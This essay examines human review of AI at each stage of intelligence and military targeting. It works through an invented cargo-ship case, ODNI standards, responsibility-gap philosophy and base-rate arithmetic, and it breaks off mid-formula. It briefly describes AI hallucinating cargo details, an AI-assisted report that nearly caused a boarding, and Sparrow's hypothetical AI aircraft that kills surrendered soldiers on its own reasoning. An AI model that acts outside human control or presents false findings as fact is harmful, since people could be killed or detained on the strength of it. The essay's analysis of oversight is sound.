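# Human review of AI in high-stakes intelligence judgements

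## How intelligence judgements are made and who can check them

Intelligence agencies gather information about foreign states, armed groups and individuals, and write reports that help governments and armed forces make decisions. AI now does some of this work. In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, McMahon (2024) lists image recognition, translation and sorting tips sent to the FBI among the tasks that agencies have given to AI or plan to. Human review means that a person examines the software's output before anyone relies on it. Review matters most for consequential judgements, which are findings that can lead to death, detention, intrusive surveillance or conflict between states if they are wrong.

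The people who act on an intelligence report can seldom check it themselves. In *AI and expertise*, Martin describes intelligence as a form of delegation in which decision-makers rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret for them. A military planner cannot inspect an enemy's missiles, so the planner trusts work that has passed through a series of other people, and AI adds more steps to that process.

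In an invented case, a cargo ship, the Orsa, leaves port with a declared load of irrigation pipes. A navy suspects it is carrying missile parts to an armed group. Before anyone boards or sinks the ship, someone or something must decide what to collect, what the data show, what they mean, whether to release the report, and whether to act on it. These five decision points are called collecting, identifying, assessing, releasing and acting.

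### Collecting and identifying

A collection manager, the officer who shares out satellites, aircraft and interception among competing requests, decides whether the Orsa is worth watching. AI can help by cueing, which means using one signal or score to direct a sensor, an interception or an analyst's attention to a person or place. For example, a program might compare the transponder signals of several thousand ships and flag the Orsa because it went silent for nine hours. The CIA was using software in roughly this way by 2023. Fortune (2024) reported that it alerted analysts outside office hours to developments that might be important, though for secrecy the alert could tell them only that something needed a look. The argument for such tools is that there is too much material for people to review unaided. Getting through all of it would take millions of analysts, according to *Human-centred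 ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory.

Checking a cue means asking what triggered it and how many innocent ships also go silent. It also means looking at a sample of the ships the program did not flag, because otherwise nobody learns what it missed.

Once pictures and intercepts arrive, someone must decide what they show. An imagery analyst studies eleven long crates on the Orsa's deck, and a linguist listens to a call in which a man mentions that the pipes are aboard. Software can find the crates, compare them with known missile canisters, and transcribe and translate the call. The useful check is independent review, in which the reviewer consults evidence other than the software's output, such as the original audio or data from a different type of sensor. A reviewer who reads only the translated line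 can tell little beyond whether it makes sense in English.

Dstl separates puzzles from mysteries. New information can settle a puzzle, such as whether the crates are missile canisters, and somebody can check the answer. What the armed group would do with the missiles next year is a mystery. An analyst may know which events to watch for and still never know the answer. So an agency can measure how often its software mislabels crates if someone has opened enough of them, but it will struggle to score the software's assessments of mysteries. Dstl's researchers also found it hard to measure what AI did for analysts, partly because people rarely know what would have happened if they had acted differently.

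### Turning data into a finished assessment

At the assessing point, an analyst writes down what the raw data (the photograph, the call, the nine silent hours) mean. After the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, as McMahon recounts, the US Congress passed a law in 2004 that led to common standards for analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, set them out in Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the office amended in 2022, contains nine standards of tradecraft. Among other things, analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate information from assumptions and judgements, and examine plausible alternatives.

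For the Orsa, the information is that the ship went silent, that it carries eleven long crates, and that a man said the pipes were aboard. The assumption is that "pipes" is a code word. The judgement is that the ship carries missile parts. The obvious alternative is that the crew went silent to hide from pirates and that the crates hold pipes. Since the whole case depends on the assumption about the code word, the analyst should state it and explain how the judgement would change if it is wrong.

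ODNI also prescribes how analysts express uncertainty. For likelihood they choose from seven bands, and should keep to one column of terms:

| Probability | Term | Alternative term |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
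| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

A confidence level describes how well the evidence supports a judgement, whereas likelihood describes how probable the event is. ODNI forbids analysts to put the two in the same sentence, so a proper report would read: "It is likely that the Orsa carries missile parts. We have low confidence in this judgement, because it rests on one intercepted call." A commander who saw only the first sentence could not tell whether the judgement rested on three good sources or on a guess about slang.

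In practice, analysts and agencies apply the confidence levels inconsistently because the directive did not define them, according to the National Intelligence University. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, calls the seven-band scale restrictive and cumbersome and thinks analysts are "quite unlikely" to use it, which the writer defines as less than 30 percent of the time. On ODNI's scale, 30 percent falls inside the "unlikely" band rather than at a boundary.

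A large language model, an AI system trained on text that answers questions and drafts documents, can now write a whole assessment and use terms such as "likely" and "low confidence" in the right places. McMahon sets out what such a tool would need to do to meet two of the nine standards, on separating facts from judgements and on alternatives. It must cite its source documents so that the analyst can open them and recreate the finding, and it must keep description separate from interpretation. McMahon's example is a surveillance team's notes on an espionage suspect who drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and then pulled over. A tool that reports only that the suspect drove evasively has already made a judgement, and the reader can no longer see the facts behind it. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool must revise its finding. McMahon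 thinks AI tools may well be able to meet these conditions, but says the human analyst must stay responsible for the assessment.

Checking an AI draft about the Orsa is therefore slow. The reviewer opens the intercept, confirms what the man said, and tries to find an innocent explanation for the same material.

### Releasing the report

A senior analyst or editor normally reads a report and decides whether it is fit to release. AI can put the text into the standard format, tidy the wording and check that each claim has a citation. This makes the reviewer's job harder in one way, because polish is now a weaker sign that someone took care over the report.

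The reviewer also sees less than the analyst saw. An essay in The Cipher Brief argues that the finished document leaves out the hypotheses the analyst considered and the source biases the analyst weighed. It proposes using more AI to fix this, with tools that record each step so that later readers can search and audit the reasoning. Such a log would help a good deal if it recorded what the tool actually did, but not if the tool wrote a neat justification afterwards.

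A reviewer first needs to know that a machine was involved. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that a US standard from December 2024 covers how intelligence officers should cite AI-generated reports and services, including classification models. ODNI also requires agencies to evaluate their analysis against the nine standards. But those evaluations are periodic and their lessons go into training, so they might well get to a bad report on the Orsa only after the boarding.

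### From nomination to damage assessment

The report now arrives at a military headquarters, where a commander decides whether to act on it. That could mean boarding a ship, launching a cyber operation or firing a missile. AI can rank targets, suggest weapons and speed up damage estimates.

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US armed forces' manual on targeting, staff first nominate the Orsa for development and open an electronic folder for the intelligence, legal and planning material. The commander can then ask intelligence agencies to vet the target by checking whether it really does what the folder claims, but their replies are not binding. Because vetting every target would strain the agencies, the Joint Chiefs advise reserving it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible civilian use. As a cargo ship, the Orsa would probably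 qualify.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) include a sample folder on an invented shipping company that is a front for a terrorist group. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency concur, and the National Security Agency abstains. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, concurs but wants an "Unidentified Area" on one graphic relabelled "Recreation Area" and added to the collateral damage considerations. That is a real contribution, since someone looked at the picture again and found a place where civilians might gather, although the sample's collateral damage entry still records that nobody submitted any considerations. The entry for sources, by contrast, has room for a report's serial number, originator and date, so a reader who doesn't look up the report learns that it exists but not what it says.

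After vetting, a board validates the target by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, then places it on a target list, with or without restrictions. Staff then nominate the target again, this time for action within a set period, and the commander approves, amends or rejects the combined list. Planners match weapons to the target and estimate the harm to bystanders. The Joint Chiefs do not allow a strike decision to rest on numbers alone, and they refer cases whose expected collateral damage exceeds a set threshold to the defense secretary or the president.

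All of this assumes there is enough time. For unexpected targets, the manual provides a faster sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, which allows for staff knowing the target in less detail. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete the first five steps with much less coordination and approval. If the Orsa is six hours from port, the agencies may not have time to vote.

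Just before the strike, the crew confirm the target's identity by sight or with sensors. This check can establish that the ship below is the Orsa, but not what is in the crates. Damage assessment has a similar limit. The standard folder has headings for physical damage, functional damage, collateral damage, how the munitions performed, wider effects, and whether to attack again, but none for whether the original identification was right. A commander who wants to check that has to do it earlier, by asking who identified the cargo and from what evidence, and by having someone re-examine the photograph and the call.

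### Where the person stands

Writers on military AI describe a person's role by its relation to a "loop", the cycle from data to action. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves, as when a boarding party waits for the commander's order. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds unless a supervisor stops it. For example, software redirects a drone to follow the Orsa, and a watch officer has two minutes to cancel. With a human out of the loop, the system finishes the task without human approval or supervision.

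The CIA may already have tried this last arrangement at the assessment stage. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) attributes the news to the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) gives a weaker version, in which Ellis said only that the agency had used AI to generate a report for the first time, and that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". It is unclear from either account whether anybody checked the text before it went out.

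Most tools in use are decision-support systems, which sort data, rank options or make recommendations but leave the formal decision to a person. The label can mislead, because if a program ranks ships by suspicion and analysts only have time for the top fifty, the program has in effect decided about the ship in four-hundredth place.

A person in any of these positions can err in two opposite directions. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even against other evidence. An analyst accepts the missile label, for example, even though the Orsa's loading weights are on the desk and fit steel pipe. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to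 reject a machine's output, often after seeing it err, even when it is the better guide. An analyst who once saw the crate detector mistake a lifeboat for a missile canister ignores it from then on, although it is right more often than the analyst. Some analysts told Dstl that working with certain AI systems felt like baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius. That response may be fair if the tool is poor, and is aversion only if the tool is right more often than they are.

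"Human in the loop" describes one decision point at a time, but people often use it as if it covered the whole chain. Suppose software handles every decision point in the Orsa case except the last. A program flags the silent transponder, and a classifier labels the crates as missile canisters. A language model reads the intercept and reports that the cargo includes guidance units, which is a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact. The same model puts the text in the usual format and adds "very likely", and a busy officer forwards it. The commander skips vetting because the ship is close to port. A lawyer confirms that missile parts bound for this group are a lawful target, and the commander approves the strike.

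The lawyer and the commander conscientiously considered whether to strike a ship carrying missile parts, but nobody checked the intelligence that this ship was carrying any. The danger is realistic. In 2026, US forces came close to boarding a Chinese vessel because of a flawed report that an analyst had prepared with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

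A reviewer could have caught the error at any of the handovers between decision points, which is a reason to be wary of plans to remove those handovers. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), also in *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes replacing the traditional cycle with a real-time exchange in which collection, analysis and dissemination happen at once. Commanders would get warnings sooner, but the report on the Orsa would have kept changing while people acted on it. An agency that worked this way would have to choose deliberately when to stop and have someone open the original photograph.

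## Arguments for and against letting AI decide

Every handover in the Orsa case takes time, and people who want AI to decide more often doubt that the time is well spent. Their first argument is that agencies collect more than people can read. US agencies also have fewer experienced analysts now, partly because of the buyouts and early retirements that Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis* describes. The CIA already uses language models on a platform called OSIRIS to summarise publicly available material, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*. If nobody would otherwise have looked at a message, they argue, it would go unjudged without the machine.

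Another objection to human review is that it causes delay. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology because none exists, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*. Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, warns in the proposal *Software-Defined Intelligence* that US agencies could become obsolete before they notice. Both are worried about institutions, but delay can also kill people. If the Orsa really does carry guidance units and a proper review takes nine hours, the missiles may be ashore before the commander has a checked report. It is much harder to identify people who died because a correct warning came late than the victims of a mistaken strike, so arguments about human review probably undercount deaths from delay.

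Human analysts are also fallible. Skiadas (2025), in *AI and ML as a Strategic Force Multiplier*, cites Richards Heuer's work for the CIA on the psychology of analysis and a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. Kahneman and Klein concluded that expert intuition is trustworthy where events follow regular patterns and experts learn how their past judgements turned out. Intelligence analysts often have neither advantage. But the shortage of feedback also weakens the case for letting AI decide, because an agency that cannot score its analysts' forecasts of what an armed group intends cannot show that software makes better ones.

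### From fewer errors to permission to decide

Even if a machine errs less than people do, letting it decide needs further argument, because saving more lives overall does not always justify putting particular people at risk. Simpson and Müller (2015) offer such an argument for weapons that choose their own targets in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. They start from an example by the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so the expected number of deaths is 40. Lenman compares two policies, and Simpson and Müller add two more.

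| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it multiplies the risk to a million people by five for the benefit of everyone else. Policy G makes everyone safer, although unequally. Simpson and Müller think killer robots could resemble G, because the attacker's soldiers would face no risk and civilians on the other side would face less than they do from a human army. Policy H would be fairer, but it isn't possible in a war where only one side fights with robots. Simpson and Müller therefore allow such weapons on two conditions: the risk to those civilians must be lower than it would be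 from an all-human force, and as low as the technology can make it.

The first condition is stricter than it looks because it concerns a civilian's risk from the whole campaign, not the error rate per strike. Suppose a human staff approves 100 targets a week and gets ten wrong. With AI, the same staff approves 500 and gets 4 percent wrong, which is 20. The error rate has fallen by more than half, but the number of wrongful attacks has doubled. Unless the faster campaign also ends the war much sooner, the AI-assisted army fails the test. Advocates therefore need to account for the number of strikes as well as the error rate. Simpson and Müller say that whether robots would lower the risk is a deep and difficult question, and cite the roboticist Ronald Arkin for the view that they would and Noel Sharkey against it.

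Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, argue that it is misleading to compare a seemingly error-free machine with an error-prone human, because people and software produce targeting decisions together. This seems right for every system in which a person still signs off. It doesn't refute the case for delegation, though, since someone could measure the errors that people and software make together and compare them with the errors of unaided staff.

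### Intelligence as delegation

Another argument for letting AI decide starts from the view of Martin, a counterintelligence analyst who writes under a pen name, that intelligence already relies on delegated judgement. A minister who acts on a stranger's reading of a photograph has already given up judging the evidence personally, so it can seem arbitrary to object when a program does the reading instead.

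Whether the inference holds depends on what delegation transfers. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, treats delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. An agency that gives the Orsa photograph to an analyst also gives that analyst a duty, and can later question, retrain or dismiss them for neglecting it. If a classifier does the work instead, the duty remains with the agency.

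A defender of delegation can reply that nobody expects a satellite to bear responsibility either, because the agency that operates it does. That is a fair reply, but the argument for delegation shows only that decision-makers need not examine the evidence themselves. Someone may still need to answer for how a person or machine examined it.

### What the law of armed conflict requires

Three rules govern an attack. Distinction requires the attacker to target only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. Under the rule of precautions, the attacker must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose methods that limit civilian harm.

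In the Orsa case, the principle of distinction requires deciding whether the crates hold missile parts and whether that makes a merchant ship a lawful target. Proportionality requires weighing the crew's lives against the benefit of keeping the missiles from the armed group. Precautions include finding out whether the navy could board the ship instead of sinking it.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the United Nations, argues that these judgements are qualitative and depend on context, and that statistical inference cannot replace them. It calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. It also argues that an officer who cannot see how unreliable an inference is applies the law to a picture of the situation that the officer cannot test.

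The strength of the objection depends on the rule. Much of distinction is a matter of fact, so a better detector would help with it. Researchers can also test software on the clearer legal questions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) presents a benchmark of legal risk and moral harm when language models make military decisions. Such a test works where the law gives a clear answer, as when a model proposes bombing a hospital that nobody is using for military purposes. Proportionality rarely has a single correct answer, because the legal standard is what a reasonable commander would have concluded, and reasonable commanders differ. A model might learn to give verdicts that a reasonable commander could reach, in which case incompetence would no longer be the reason to keep a person making these judgements.

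Lawfulness doesn't settle whether to strike, either. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, under British doctrine the legal adviser considers "could we" and the policy adviser "should we". One hypothetical case in the essay is a commander, responsible for scores of coalition deaths, who is in a compound near a site of great cultural significance. Intelligence has positively identified the commander, and the estimated harm to bystanders is within limits. But the commander is also talking to a faction that is quietly exploring a ceasefire, and is about to move to an unknown place. According to the essay, no algorithm resolves this, though AI may one day surpass people at weighing such considerations. The essay's case for having a human decide therefore seems to rest mainly on the need for someone to accept accountability for the result.

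### Who answers for a death

Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does. Matthias argues that if a machine learns, neither can predict its behaviour, even in principle, so neither can fairly be held responsible. On this view, society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

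Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, uses this gap in responsibility to argue against autonomous weapons. In his example, an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has full knowledge of the situation and its own reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow considers whether to blame the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine. The programmers may have warned the buyers of the danger, and could not control what the system learned afterwards. The officer gave orders, but these did not determine which target the machine chose. Punishing the machine would mean something only if it could suffer in a way that moved us. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them, but not mature enough to take the blame.

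Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death. In his view, an army that kills without this accountability treats its enemies "like vermin", and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were.

Matthias and Sparrow differ on what creates the responsibility gap, and the difference matters for intelligence software. For Matthias, unpredictability is enough. Sparrow disagrees and gives artillery as an example: shells sometimes land off target, but the officer who accepted that risk by firing remains responsible. A program that sometimes labels pipes as missiles is much more like the shell than like the aircraft with reasons of its own. On Sparrow's view, whoever chose to rely on the program can still be held responsible for its mistakes. The gap becomes a risk only as systems begin to choose targets in some fuller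 sense, and philosophers do not agree on when that would be.

Simpson and Müller argue that even then someone is responsible. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, is responsible for killings by the children his group abducted and armed. Giving a dangerous task to someone not quite fit for it is negligence, so those higher up are not excused because the child or robot was nearly competent.

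Simpson and Müller then ask who is to blame when a properly built system fails, and answer with the example of a bridge. Engineers must build it to a required standard of reliability, called its tolerance level. Officials inspect it, and drivers obey the weight limit. If a 7-ton truck breaks a bridge marked for 5 tons, the driver is responsible. If a flood expected once in 300 years brings it down, perhaps nobody is, because the extra money for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere. Applied to weapons, this reasoning could permit a robot that wrongly attacks one civilian for every 100 combatants, if no better robot were possible and human soldiers did worse. Nobody would be to blame for that civilian's death, although Simpson and Müller's discussion of drug makers suggests that someone might still owe compensation.

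A lower error rate can make a death blameless, but it does not explain to the family why it happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), as summarised in *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), divided the responsibility gap into four: culpability, where nobody is to blame; moral accountability and public accountability, where nobody can explain why; and active responsibility, where nobody is in a position to prevent the harm. Tolerance levels deal well with blame and prevention, but not with explanation. A relative who asked why the Orsa sank would be told, truthfully, that the classifier was performing to specification, and this would explain almost nothing.

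The scheme also needs records of the software's errors. Simpson and Müller point out that one patient's hallucinations cannot show whether a malaria drug is within tolerance, since that takes figures for the whole population. Likewise, one mislabelled cargo cannot show whether the software is within tolerance. An agency that never counted its software's errors could not honestly call the Orsa an acceptable error, and if the counts are secret, nobody outside the agency can check the claim.

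### Dignity and the distant bomb

Some people would object to machines deciding to kill even if a person did answer for every death. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, by ICRAC, a group that campaigns against robot weapons, says that almost everyone who considered the idea found it abhorrent. It proposes a "Principle of Human Control" but concedes that existing law and philosophy neither contain the principle nor necessarily imply it. On this view, a person killed because of a machine's decision suffers a further wrong, because no one considered whether that person should die.

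Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, weighs respect against the ethical case for letting machines select targets. One objection to the dignity argument is that a bomb dropped from 10,000 metres doesn't consider anyone either. Sparrow's 2007 paper partly answers this by arguing that anti-personnel mines are wrong in part because nobody decides who will step on them. If dignity requires a human decision about the target, it is acceptable to fire a cruise missile at a building that an officer chose for a reason, but not to use mines or indiscriminate shelling. Some human decisions would also be unacceptable, since an officer who approves a list of names without reading the files has not considered those people in any useful sense.

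Another view is that letting a machine decide is wrong in itself. On this view, dropping a bomb from a distance can be acceptable, but a machine's verdict is not, however careful. Defenders of this view must explain why a careful machine shows less respect than a careless human. One explanation is that moral reasoning cannot be reduced to rules and machines cannot act for the right reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, rejects both this argument and Sparrow's, and concludes that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle.

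The civilians at risk may see the dignity objection differently. If a machine halved their chance of being killed by mistake, the objection would require them to accept twice the risk so that any mistake would be a human's. Some people might choose that, but it is hard to believe that most would. A principle meant to protect civilians should not depend on the revulsion felt by people who are in no danger.

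### Assessments that others can challenge

A commander or minister who receives an assessment needs to be able to dispute it. Just Security says that agencies must be able to explain how they reached their conclusions, which means understanding a tool's training data, biases and ways of failing. Companies that sell such tools often want to keep this information secret. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* adds that analysts weigh competing interpretations, assess confidence and bring out dissent, and says that AI cannot think. It bases that claim partly on a language model's answer when asked whether it can reason, which is poor evidence either way. The case for being able to dispute an assessment doesn't depend on whether AI can think, because a brilliant analyst who refused to give reasons would also be a problem.

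The reply is that human reasoning is not very open either. Finished reports leave out rival hypotheses, a criticism made in The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, and analysts forget how they reached a view or tidy up the account. A reviewer can rerun software with one piece of evidence removed, which is impossible with an analyst who has already seen it. If the Orsa assessment stays at "very likely" without the intercept about the pipes, something is wrong with it. The test takes time, and it shows only which inputs mattered. Finding out whether the man on the phone was really using a code word requires other evidence.

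The ability to challenge a judgement also matters after a mistake. War on the Rocks cites the 2021 review of an erroneous US strike in Kabul, which reconstructed what the analysts saw and what they assumed. If nobody can trace how an AI system nominated a target, a later inquiry has much less to learn from. An agency can keep the inputs, outputs and versions of its software, so this is an argument for keeping them and against any tool that makes that impossible, rather than against AI as such.

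### Whether a signature restores responsibility

The usual remedy for these worries is to have a person approve the decision. Sparrow expected that to work only for a while, because fighting gets faster, jammers can cut the link between a weapon and its overseer, and once one country removes the human, others have a strong incentive to follow. Simpson and Müller think this fatalism is premature, because states agreed in the 1997 Ottawa Treaty to give up anti-personnel mines.

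Sparrow's other doubt about approval applies even when there is plenty of time. A fighter pilot's computer turns radar returns into icons that mark other aircraft as friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, it is unclear that the pilot who fired should be held responsible. The commander who approved the strike on the Orsa relied on software in the same way. Drawing on reported Israeli practice, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that such software does more than assist, because it already takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can constrain or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions.

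The person who signs off can become a "moral crumple zone", a term the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined for the human nearest an automated system who absorbs the blame when the whole arrangement fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* says this is especially likely where human approval amounts to rubber-stamping. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people who oversee AI, describes how software that restricts an overseer's choices can prevent accidents but also weakens the link between the overseer's actions and the outcome, in extreme cases leaving the overseer as a scapegoat.

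A signature restores responsibility when the signer could have found the fault and refused. One standard for this is "meaningful human control". *Crisis Governance at the Joints* gives two conditions for it. The system must respond to the relevant facts and to human reasons (tracking), and a responsible person or institution must understand it (tracing). In the Orsa case, the questions are whether the commander could get the original recording, had time to have a linguist hear it, and could refuse without damaging a career. If not, the signature only identifies someone for an inquiry to punish. Punishment might make later officers more cautious, but officers who can't check anything can only refuse more often, and they would refuse good targets along with bad ones. Logs should record what the commander could see when approving, as well as the decision.

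### Approval at speed

Human approval does not give people control if it comes too fast to be informed. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. According to War on the Rocks, a thousand strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each.

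That number assumes that strikes are reviewed one at a time. Fifty teams working in parallel would have 72 minutes per strike, so a high tempo is weak evidence of rushed review unless we also know how many qualified reviewers there are and how long a proper check takes. The report that Israeli officers spent 20 seconds on each person nominated by the Lavender system is more worrying, because it describes actual review time.

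Woodcock and Dorsey argue that friction is useful because delay leaves time for doubt and for checking the facts and the law. They also worry that if everyone works at machine speed, the legal standard will change, and a glance may come to count as a feasible precaution. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses a method leaving no time to verify cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. That seems a sound rule for a planned campaign, but an incoming missile is different because the enemy determines how much time there is.

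Automated air defences show one way to keep some human control. People approve a class of targets and set narrow limits in advance, and the system fires within those limits without further approval. This works because few innocent things behave like an incoming missile, whereas many innocent ships can behave like a suspect cargo ship.

For slower decisions, an essay in War on the Rocks argues that armed forces should redesign their oversight because its present form cannot work at machine speed. AI could find relevant precedents, flag sensitivities among allies, or act as a live red team, a standing opponent that tests every recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. The essay acknowledges that software may already have chosen the options a commander sees, and that questioning a machine's reasoning can take up the time the machine saved.

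A red team that works from the same faulty translation as the original model will probably approve the Orsa strike, since the strike looks lawful and strategically sound if the guidance units exist. Redesigned oversight would still have to include independent review, and although software can do some of that quickly, it can't make a satellite pass overhead sooner. In the essay *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a US naval intelligence analyst, adds that platforms which reward speed and legibility gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain, and that the damage rarely appears as immediate error. An agency's fast process could therefore pass its early tests while the agency loses the people able to notice when it fails.

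### What greater accuracy would change

Suppose years of tests showed that an AI system misidentified one cargo in 10,000, while good analysts misidentified one in 100. Much of the case against delegating identification to AI would then no longer apply. Worries about hallucination and poor classification would shrink, and so would the factual part of the distinction objection. The rule of precautions might even favour delegation. It requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, so if the software were the best means of verification, a commander who relied on a tired analyst instead would have to justify that choice.

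Proportionality and the "should we" question would remain, because a record of judging cargoes is of little help in weighing harm to a crew against a military advantage. The dignity objection would also remain in the version that condemns a verdict simply because a machine made it, though fewer people might find it persuasive. The responsibility gap would still arise, but less often. Under Simpson and Müller's scheme, a better system would probably have a higher proportion of remaining errors for which nobody is to blame, since careless design and misuse would cause fewer of them.

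More accurate AI would probably worsen the "moral crumple zone", in which people are blamed for failures of automated systems they had little control over. A reviewer who finds one error in 10,000 cases has little reason to keep looking, but their name would still be on the approval. War on the Rocks predicts that people will defer to machines more as the machines become more capable.

If testing showed that an AI system was accurate, reviewers would have less need to challenge its individual assessments in ordinary use, much as patients take drugs without understanding how they work. But in intelligence, unlike in most of medicine, the subject may be trying to fool the test. Once smugglers learn that the software looks for long crates, they will pack missiles in short ones, and last year's accuracy figure will no longer show how reliable the software is.

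## What the arithmetic of rare threats and busy reviewers shows

Software with an impressive accuracy figure can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. How often it is wrong depends on the base rate, the share of a population that has the property an agency is searching for. Suppose an agency screens 1,000,000 people, 100 of whom are planning attacks. Its software detects 90 percent of the real threats and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would produce 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false positives, so only about 8 percent of the people it flagged would be real threats.

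Most of the software's flags are wrong even though it clears 99.9 percent of innocent people. It is easy to assume otherwise, a mistake statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. Finding every threat would barely help, because only 100 of 1,100 flags, or 9 percent, would be correct. Cutting the false flags to a tenth, without finding any more threats, would raise the share to 47 percent. epicenter.works' *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR* uses the same population with a 1 percent error rate, which gives 99 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so about 1 percent of flags are right.

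The numbers in the example favor the software. Programs that look for intruders on computer networks face a similar problem, and according to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most of those that used machine learning had false alarm rates of around 1 in 100. Only a rare exception had a rate as low as 1 in 1,000. Terrorists are also much rarer than 1 in 10,000 people. Sageman (2021), in *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate*, estimates that Western countries have about three new global jihadists per 100 million people per year. If the agency's software screened 100 million people, including three such jihadists, it would flag about three real threats and 100,000 innocent people.

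The agency can do much better by screening fewer people. Jonas and Harper argue in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* that agencies should gather information about specific suspects rather than search whole populations for patterns. Suppose the agency screens 1,000 associates of a known bomb-maker, 20 of whom are involved. The same software would flag 18 real threats and about one innocent person, so about 95 percent of its flags would be right. Choosing whom to screen, at the collecting stage, can therefore matter more than any improvement to the software.

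### What a reviewer adds

Now the agency has a person review each of the 1,090 flags. A reviewer with independent evidence, such as original recordings or a source the software never used, keeps 95 percent of the true flags and rejects 80 percent of the false ones. A reviewer who sees only the software's summary keeps every true flag and rejects the 10 percent of false ones whose summaries look odd. These rates are invented, and experiments on people who receive AI advice are a better guide to how real reviewers behave. The table includes half a person because its figures are averages.

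| Who has checked the flags | Real threats still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| A reviewer with only the summary | 90 | 900 | 9% |
| A reviewer with independent evidence | 85.5 | 200 | 30% |

How much a review raises the share of true flags depends on how much more often the reviewer keeps a true flag than a false one. The reviewer with independent evidence keeps 95 percent of true flags and 20 percent of false ones, a ratio of 4.75. Multiplying the original odds of 90 true flags to 1,000 false ones by 4.75 gives about 428 to 1,000, so about 30 percent of the flags this reviewer keeps are true. The ratio for the reviewer with only the summary is 1.1, so the odds barely change. The agency's records would show a human in the loop in both cases.

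Independent reviewers also wrongly clear some real threats, in this case 4.5 of the 90, while correctly clearing 800 innocent people. Their review does more good than harm unless missing a threat is more than about 180 times as bad as acting against an innocent person.

### How sure is sure enough

Whether 8 or 30 percent is enough depends on what the agency plans to do. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged person is a real threat, C_false the cost of acting against an innocent person, and C_miss the cost of leaving a real threat alone. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of acting is then (1 − *p*) × C_false, and the expected cost of holding back is *p* × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when the second number is larger, which rearranges to:

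*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

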